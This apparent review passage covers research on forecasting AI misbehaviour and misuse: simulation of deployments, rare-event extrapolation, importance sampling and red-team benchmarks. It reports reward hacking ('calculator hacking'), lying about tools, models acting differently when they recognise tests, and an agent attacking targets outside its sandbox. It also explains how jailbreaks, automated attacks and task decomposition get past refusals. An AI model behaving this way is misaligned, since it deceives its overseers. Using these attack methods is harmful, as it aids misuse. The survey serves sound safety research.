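score = −[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] / N.

Lower scores are better, and common behaviours can affect the average much more than rare ones. Three categories largely determined the result. Simulation gained a lot on lying about tools, where it correctly predicted a threefold rise, but lost more than that on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. The differences in the other 17 categories sum to nearly zero.

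Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Splitting the categories this way favours simulation in the first group and the no-change assumption in the second, because the no-change assumption is by definition off by at least 1.5 times in the first group and by less in the second. A developer also doesn't know before release which group a category will fall into. The overall comparison is therefore fairer, and it shows no gain from simulation.

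Across the study's 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of that may reflect stable differences between categories. Fabricated facts were far more common than extremism in both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so using an earlier model's rates as the forecast for a later one would also give a high correlation.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

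In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched the web. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score in training without doing what its developer wanted. After the behaviour appeared in GPT-5.1, Williams and colleagues' automated auditor detected it in a simulated deployment of that model, so they conclude that the method would have revealed it before release. Prompts chosen for past failures would probably have missed it, because no earlier model had failed in that way.

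This is one retrospective success with a fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how reliably the auditor finds new problems. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, and an audit of real conversations found none. That conclusion assumes the auditor catches any new kind that appears at least ten times in the sample.

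Simulation greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been closer, with the actual rate about three times as high.

To find out what goes wrong in such cases, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations. The total error then splits into two parts:

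forecast / actual rate = (simulated rate on old openings / simulated rate on new openings) × (simulated rate on new openings / actual rate).

The first part measures the effect of a change in what users ask, and the second measures how far the test environment differs from the live product. The two can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other below. For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the live product exactly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that sampled replies differently from the live product, a problem they have since fixed.

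This is encouraging, because engineers can fix a test environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But all these models came out within about seven months of one another, and people used them in similar ways. Williams and colleagues say the results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Even while a single model was in service, the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week than it did between successive models. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of that weekly variation. The researchers now think they should sample only the most recent conversations.

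OpenAI has since changed how it uses the method. For the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), it simulated both the old and the new model and compared the results, so that errors common to both would cancel. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that disallowed replies about mental health would fall by roughly 40%. Simulations of GPT-5.5 on its own conversations were off by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method too much.

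AI agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their replies depend on files, websites and other systems that change constantly. OpenAI cannot let an unreleased model act on live systems to see whether it causes damage, so another language model simulates the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. They gave the simulator the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a judge had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Without these resources, it chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time.

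The coding simulations have had one informal success. Before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, they suggested that the new model would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then monitored its employees' actual use and saw increases similar in size to those in the simulations.

### When a model recognises the test

Forecasts can also be wrong because a model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Williams and colleagues showed a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional test runs as tests. It labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations (5.38%). The traditional tests contained obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request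 to produce a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations mislabelled as tests, users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

These figures show that a model can tell the difference when asked, but not how often it notices unprompted. To measure that, the researchers searched GPT-5.2's private reasoning for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment. They found such statements in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

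The effect on a forecast depends on how much the model changes its behaviour. Suppose it recognises a share a of test runs, and misbehaves at rate r₁ when it does and r₀ when it doesn't. The measured rate is

a · r₁ + (1 − a) · r₀.

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test (r₀) and 0.2% of the time when it does (r₁). A test that the model always recognises will measure a rate of 0.2%. In real use, where it might suspect a test 5% of the time, the rate would be 0.96%, almost five times as high. Comparisons between models can mislead for the same reason. A new model that recognises half of all test runs would score 0.6% and look 40% safer than an old one that recognises none, even if both behave identically with real users.

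Tests can also overstate the danger, because a model may act carelessly if it believes that nothing around it is real. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention the internet, the model attacked targets outside the challenge, and it often considered that the environment might be fake. If the model attacks only when the environment really is fake, the test overstates the danger. OpenAI notes, however, that models from other developers have wrongly described real systems as simulated before doing something they shouldn't have.

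Replaying real conversations makes models less likely to recognise a test, but they sometimes still do. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Test awareness does not seem to explain this drop, because flags fell by about 57% on tasks where neither model mentioned a test. However, the models may have recognised some tests without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

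The way OpenAI selects Challenging Prompts is a likelier cause of their poor forecasts than models' awareness of being tested. Awareness is probably not the cause because these prompts come from real conversations, and OpenAI says that tests drawn from real traffic do not have this problem. The researchers ran their detector on coding benchmarks, exam questions and tests for scheming and reward hacking, all of which look artificial.

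### Using WildChat instead of private conversations

Normally, only a model's developer has recent user conversations to replay. To see whether outsiders could use the method, Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations. WildChat's creators gathered these between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their chats. Williams's team had newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of the conversations.

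Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data, but they were still useful. They correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is well short of reliable for a regulator trying to tell whether a new model is safer than the last.

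*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) added more OpenAI models and examined where the forecasts fail. WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though they took place more than a year before that model existed. But forecast errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so the sample gives a model few chances to make the mistakes that occur in long tasks.

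Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to judge deceptive intent. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error on misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

The best evidence in favour of adversarial tests comes from Sheahan and Carroll, who also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge replies to 10,000 everyday prompts from WildChat, then compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke deception, misuse and other serious failures. For the 11 models on both lists, the two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

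Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Ordinary chat may reveal something about a model's general safety that carries over to high-stakes situations, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday failings such as making things up. In either case, ranking models from several companies is easier than the task Challenging Prompts did poorly on, which was predicting whether one kind of failure would rise or fall between two successive releases. The comparison also lacks real-world rates for the other companies' models. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

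### One company's chat traffic

All the comparisons with real rates come from OpenAI, which has tested its own method on its own models. The conversations come only from ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, external use of Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), and everything sent through the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. People may behave differently in those settings.

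The rates before and after release both come from automated graders, so an accurate forecast means only that the grader flagged about as many replies as expected. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies and the grader wrongly flags another 5. The forecast and the measured rate could both be 10, a perfect match, even though half the flags were wrong. If the next model halved the true rate and the false flags stayed constant, the measured rate would fall by only a quarter. OpenAI acknowledges that its grader for fabricated facts produces more false positives than its other graders. Graders that rely on a model's private reasoning may also miss more bad behaviour as models change. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

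OpenAI's simulations are also of little use for measuring rare failures, since the company does not expect them to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Skilled misuse may be rarer than that, and a few successful attacks among many millions of messages would barely change any of the rates in the study.

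## Can a small test forecast failures that appear only at large scale?

A test that finds no failures puts an upper bound on a model's failure rate, and replaying past conversations measures failures common enough to appear in the sample. Neither helps much when a developer can test 1,000 prompts and expects users to send a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful response, which pass-or-fail results don't record. Two prompts may both draw refusals in a test even if this probability is 1 in 1,000 for one and 1 in a billion for the other.

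Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimated how likely each prompt in a set was to elicit an unwanted output. They found that the highest of these probabilities tends to rise in a regular way as the set grows, so they could extrapolate from a small test to a larger deployment. Their forecasts were usually within a factor of ten, but some were off by far more, and the method assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did.

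### The Gumbel-tail method

The method has five steps:

1. Collect test prompts from the same source as the deployment prompts.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability p, for example by sampling many answers and counting the harmful ones.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and can take any value, so no forecast can imply a probability above 1.
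4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest score among n deployment prompts, then convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The maximum of a large sample often follows one of three standard distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution here. If a Gumbel distribution has location μ and scale β, the chance of a value above ψ is

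S(ψ) = 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(ψ − μ)/β).

For high scores ε is tiny, and 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε. Taking logarithms gives a straight line,

log S(ψ) ≈ −(ψ − μ)/β = aψ + b, with a = −1/β and b = μ/β.

The scores themselves need not follow a Gumbel distribution, as long as their maximum tends towards one. If Q is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, then S(Q) = 1/n, so

−log n = aQ + b, and Q = −(log n + b)/a.

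Jones and colleagues print log n − b in the last formula, which is a sign error. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the correct version. Converting the score back to a probability gives

−log p = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a).

Because a is negative, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor, which is less than 1. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.0001 and the top 0.1% reach 0.001. −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast applies that factor again for each further tenfold increase.

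| Share of prompts | −log p | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 9.21 | 0.0001 | Test |
| Top 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.001 | Test |
| Top 0.01% | 5.18 | 0.006 | Forecast |
| Top 0.001% | 3.89 | 0.02 | Forecast |

A tester who took one answer from each of these 1,000 prompts would very probably see no failures. Among 100,000 prompts, however, the worst should produce a harmful answer about once in 50 tries. (With the misprinted sign, the forecast would be 0.99 instead of 0.02.)

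The forecast in this example is also sensitive to a few measurements. If the top 0.1% had reached 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for the top 0.001% would be 0.06, and if they had reached 0.0005, it would be 0.006. Fitting the line to ten scores instead of two reduces this problem, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which prompts happen to be in the test.

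### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each chemical or topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts, and the researchers removed any that gave away the answer. They then split the remaining prompts into test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that simulated deployment. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

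The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, forecast too low more than twice as often. Jones and colleagues also report a success rate of 86%, but that figure covers only misuse forecasts that extrapolate from 900 prompts to 90,000.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude in tests with 100 prompts to 1.3 in tests with 1,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so a forecast could be off by a factor of 1,000 and still be right that the worst prompt would almost never work.

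Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The best forecasting method can therefore depend on how much a developer minds false alarms. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared other ways of estimating rare outputs on small models. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the most accurate estimator often scored worse than one that tended to overestimate.

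In these main experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would give one particular harmful sentence, instead of sampling answers repeatedly. This takes little compute but ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked for a keyword specific to each topic. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when assuming that the worst deployment prompt would be no worse than the worst test prompt.

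That result is closer to what a developer wants to know, but the task was easier. The simulated deployments had at most 10,000 prompts, and the researchers could not measure probabilities much below 0.2% with 500 answers per prompt. A keyword in an answer also doesn't prove that the instructions would work.

The worst-prompt forecasts extrapolated by a factor of at most 900, from 100 prompts to 90,000. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would be a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to such deployments because this adds only a little length to the line on a logarithmic plot, but their experiments don't test whether the line stays straight that far.

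### Measuring rare answers with importance sampling

If a prompt's elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, a tester needs tens of thousands of answers to measure it well by ordinary sampling. Importance sampling is a standard statistical shortcut for such cases. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies it by making an unsafe copy of the model, in which the researchers weaken the internal activity associated with refusing. They sample k answers x₁ to xₖ from the copy and calculate

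estimated probability = (1/k) · Σ [P(xᵢ) / U(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ).

P(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model gives answer xᵢ, U(xᵢ) is the probability that the unsafe copy gives it, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge rules the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

On five small open-weight models, this method gave estimates close to those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. If the modified copy differs too much from the original, it may produce harmful answers that the original would almost never give and miss the ones it would. The researchers therefore searched for the intervention strength that gave the most stable estimates.

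The same experiments show how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. The researchers sent Llama-3.1-8B 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak. When the model gave one answer to each request, always picking the most likely next word, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the judge ruled at least one answer harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 0.3% with one answer to 17.9% with repeated sampling.

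Some of that increase may come from the judge. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless answers. In one example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeated sampling appeared to succeed on 100% of requests when the judge checked only for refusal phrases, but on 50% with a stricter judge and about 42% in an informal manual review.

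Better estimates for each prompt could improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, which mostly relied on the probability of one fixed sentence. The importance-sampling team used its estimates to accurately predict the worst risk among unseen prompts. But it put 30% of its 7,725 prompts in the test set and 70% in the deployment set, so it extrapolated by a factor of little more than two. The prompts were paraphrases of 309 requests and were split at random, so many requests probably appeared in both sets.

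This kind of importance sampling requires the model's weights and some examples of the failure, which are used to find a suitable unsafe copy. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, removed the need for examples by rewarding the copy during training for getting closer to the failure. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling in the settings that were easiest to check. Those settings tested only whether particular tokens appeared in the output, and the largest model had 2.6 billion parameters, so the result doesn't establish how well the method would measure harmful advice in a leading chatbot.

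People without access to a model's weights can vary the prompts instead. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce excessively long answers to prompts from an artificial distribution. They warn that these are not estimates of how often the models would do so in real use.

### When deployment prompts differ from test prompts

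The Gumbel-tail method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. That may be reasonable for ordinary users if the developer draws the test prompts from recent traffic, but it is a poor assumption for attackers who adapt. Someone who rewrites each prompt in response to the last refusal will probably write a more dangerous prompt on the thousandth try than on the first. People also share jailbreaks that work, so a prompt that was extremely rare during testing can become common within days.

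Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt, and they did not test what happens when deployment prompts come from a different distribution than the test prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this with a game in which a small language model must keep a password secret. When they took the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the others, the forecast's average squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. The forecast underestimated the worst deployment prompt in 67 of 70 cases. They also proved that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. A developer therefore can't justify a forecast just by showing that the test prompts look like real traffic overall.

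Forecasts can fail even when the distribution stays the same. Schwarzer and Niekum break down the error as

forecast score − actual highest score ≈ T + C − G.

| Term | Cause | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| T (rank) | Chance variation in the highest test and deployment scores | Too high on average, with a line fitted to ten scores |
| C (curvature) | The true tail bends away from a straight line | Too high or too low |
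| G (occupancy) | Deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks | Too low |

A fourth term appears if the test and deployment distributions differ. The occupancy term is probably the most worrying for misuse, because a small test can easily miss a rare and unusually effective attack. In the original password game, 0.32% of the prompts contained text that an algorithm had optimised to extract the password. A test of 44 prompts usually included none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually included at least one. A line fitted to the common attacks does not predict these rare ones.

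Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecasts on real WildChat prompts that the dataset's creators had marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, each of the 11 models' forecasts was too low for at least one deployment size. At the size where each model's forecast did worst, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict. In another analysis, with 5,000 test prompts, average forecasts were too high for four of five measures, including reply length and toxicity. A developer therefore can't correct the method by always raising its forecasts.

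### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Since two of these error terms depend on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, fit the line to the test set, and measure its error in predicting the deployment set. They then adjust the model's weights to reduce that error.

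A model could become easier to forecast by becoming reliably dangerous. In one training run without protection against this, the forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking a new password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks any training signal that would raise a prompt's risk score. With that protection, training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Training the model directly to leak less and correcting the forecasts afterwards each cut that error by a factor of less than 6.

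Results on real prompts were weaker. In the first runs with toxic WildChat prompts, the trained models wrote mostly asterisks instead of usable replies. A gentler version of the training kept the models working and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. It improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and the language-model risk scores were based only on the first word or so of each reply. Training against such a score could teach a model to leak the password later in its reply instead. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies each from the original and trained versions of a model with 4 billion parameters. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none. The training also reduced forecast error when the test and deployment prompts came from different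 types of attack, but only because the researchers had samples of the deployment attacks to train on, which a developer facing new attacks would not have.

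## Do red-teamers attack models the way real misusers do?

Most test prompts either ask openly for something harmful or disguise the request with a jailbreak. People who misuse chatbots often do neither. In several documented cases, they asked for ordinary things, such as a cover letter or a progress report, without revealing their harmful purpose. Tests built on such prompts predict that kind of misuse poorly, though they are more relevant to people who copy jailbreaks from the internet. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how common each kind of misuse is, because only the companies can see the conversations and they publish only selected cases.

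### Benchmark prompts and ordinary requests

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Kaur measured how similar the prompts were in wording and, using a neural network, in meaning. In wording, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the user queries. In meaning, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055. On these measures, benchmark prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to the user queries.

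Some gap is inevitable because prompts on a single theme are always more alike than a random sample of chats. But Kaur also found that the two benchmarks were roughly as far from each other as from the user queries, so adding the second benchmark to the first changes the test without bringing it closer to ordinary use.

Kaur cautions that the LMSYS sample shows ordinary use, not attack traffic. A benchmark could differ greatly from everyday chat and still resemble real attacks, which is what its designers want. Checking whether it does would take a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging existing benchmarks.

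### How complex are users' jailbreaks?

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) pooled 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets. Most came from general chatbot users. About 78,000 came from red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and 91,000 from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations.

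The researchers used software to score each side of a conversation for toxicity. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's side was toxic, and as a success if the model's side was toxic too. About 5% of the conversations were attempts by this definition, and a third of those succeeded. They then measured the complexity of 103,981 sampled conversations in 12 ways, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and how easily a language model could predict the text.

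Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than normal conversations. Across 36 comparisons, the average difference was 0.016 on Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when neither group tends to score higher. The largest difference, 0.20, was in length. It means that text from one group would be longer than text from the other in about 60% of random pairs. The DEF CON data also differed little from the general chatbot data. The two DEF CON events differed more from each other than any other two datasets did.

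This suggests that red-teamers and ordinary users write in much the same way, but the definition of a jailbreak is a serious weakness. A polite request for help with fraud counts as normal, and swearing at a chatbot counts as a failed jailbreak. Creo and colleagues also checked samples and found that most of the DEF CON and ShareGPT conversations were not jailbreak attempts. Complexity of wording also doesn't measure cunning, since someone who spreads a harmful project over ten plain questions would score as simple.

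Creo and colleagues conclude that human jailbreaks have a practical ceiling on complexity, partly because none of their measures followed a power law, a pattern in which a few extreme cases dwarf the rest. But many other distributions also have no upper limit, so the lack of a power law doesn't establish a ceiling. Their data on change over time are more useful. In WildChat, the model's replies became less toxic in June 2023, which the researchers attribute to a model update, while users' messages stayed about as toxic and complex as before. Most users apparently did not respond to a safer model with more elaborate attacks, though a few skilled ones could have done so without affecting the averages.

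### How jailbreaks change over time

A red team's collection of attacks can also go out of date. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, measured this using jailbreaks from February to December 2023. They counted only general-purpose jailbreaks, which are reusable texts that a user can attach to any harmful request. These are rare in ordinary chat; the researchers found 54 among about 19,700 WildChat prompts, or 0.3%. The true number may be higher, because they read only the 1,200 prompts that drew a toxic answer from a test model.

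Their dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites such as Reddit and Discord. The other 3,000 came from a simulation based on archived votes from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared and rated jailbreaks. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks from the site. They chose about half in proportion to total votes, to imitate novices who use well-known jailbreaks. They chose the rest in proportion to recent gains in votes, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. They then attached harmful requests from other datasets to nearly all the jailbreaks.

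The researchers trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A second detector, retrained weekly on its own classifications, missed 0.3% over the whole period, compared with about 4% for the fixed one. Both figures allow one false alarm per 1,000 harmless prompts. Retraining on human labels did no better, so the attacks must have changed slowly enough for the detector to keep up without them.

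Piet and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks changed because developers trained their models to refuse the known ones. These attackers were not reacting to the detector, which did not exist in 2023. People trying to beat a particular detector would probably change their methods faster.

The same study compared test attacks with shared ones more directly by generating new jailbreaks with GCG and AutoDAN, two methods that use a computer search to find text that breaks a model. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, the retrained detector caught 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN, even though it caught almost all the human-written ones. Automated attacks can therefore look very different from the ones people pass around, so a defence that handles one kind may fail against the other. Piet and colleagues left automated attacks out of their main dataset because they are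 less common in practice, cost more and require expertise.

### What documented misusers asked for

Neither of these studies covers misuse by organised groups, which mostly becomes public when an AI company describes the accounts it has banned. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers the largest set of such accounts, 832 that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds (560) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it to move between computers inside a network they had broken into.

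The typical account used Claude for 16 hacking techniques, and 80% of accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That looks more like a software project than the single requests in AdvBench. The figures don't separate requests Claude granted at once from those that took a jailbreak, so individual cases give a better idea of how misusers got what they wanted.

In January 2025 a man detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel, leaving one person dead and seven injured. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) quotes press reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. None of these questions needs a jailbreak. The paper presents the case as a harmful task split into harmless-looking parts, but the quoted questions don't show that he split anything up to avoid a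 refusal, and he may just have asked what he wanted to know.

**Fake job applicants.** Brown and colleagues also cite a 2025 OpenAI threat report on people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. These applicants asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, which chatbots write for honest applicants every day. The fraud was in who sent the applications, which a model can't detect from a single request.

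In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which a group used Claude Code to break into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. According to Guru and colleagues, the group connected Claude to open-source security-testing tools and built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack by itself. The group used 30 techniques. Dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk each used about as many, but the group differed in how it combined them. Brown and colleagues cite Anthropic's full report as an example of attackers who split harmful work across separate requests, so this case counts as task-splitting.

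In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two covert influence campaigns. The larger one was Russian and ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to update their bosses. According to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), this was their main use of it, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models. Much of what the centre published was original research by local staff who apparently did not know whom they worked for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

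The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports, which it allows, so they needed no jailbreak for that. They also made fake leaked documents. ChatGPT might refuse to write one if the user explained its purpose, but the text of an official-looking letter resembles routine office work. The only barrier the operators clearly had to get around was OpenAI's ban on access from Russia, and they did so with VPNs, which hide a user's location. Prompt-only tests don't measure that barrier.

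Other cases are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild it if they did. These tasks are much closer to the requests in a red-team benchmark. The case study doesn't report whether Claude refused at first or how the group got past any refusals, so it could support either view of what real attackers need.

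### Splitting a harmful task into harmless requests

Brown and colleagues argue that most misuse tests are either too easy or use hard questions that models don't treat as harmful. With a simple jailbreak template, most models they tried scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, including weak models that anyone can download. A test that easy can't show whether a stronger model gives an attacker any additional help. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one leading set of hard questions without refusing, so that set can't show whether safeguards work.

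The researchers define misuse uplift as the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes with the strong model's help, minus the share that a weak model without safeguards completes alone:

Δ = r(attack) − r(weak).

The measurement required questions that weak models get wrong and strong models refuse. Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD) has a strong model rewrite existing questions into more dangerous ones, then filters the results. In the biology set, several strong models agreed on the answer to 4,042 of 4,800 candidate questions. Claude refused 1,227 of those, and removing the ones that weak models could answer left 50.

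In a decomposition attack, a weak model breaks the forbidden question into innocent-looking ones, sends them to the strong model, and combines the answers. Brown and colleagues compared this with four jailbreak methods, giving each attack up to 12 calls to the strong model per question. The table shows the share of the 50 questions answered correctly. The third column gives the result for the best jailbreak on each model, and the last gives the result for the researchers' improved decomposition attack.

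| Target model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Decomposition did best on three of the seven models and about as well as the best jailbreak on the two Claude models. Its advantage was by far the largest on GPT-5, which refused almost every direct question but answered 48% of the smaller ones. A red team that tried only the four jailbreaks would have concluded that an attacker could get at most 19% of the answers from GPT-5, when decomposition got 51%. The choice of attack mattered less for models that refused fewer questions.

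The gain seems to come from getting around refusals, since splitting up questions that a model was willing to answer made the results worse. But the test is narrow. It has 50 multiple-choice questions, and an answer counts as correct if it matches what several strong models agreed on. The test doesn't measure whether such answers would help anyone cause harm.

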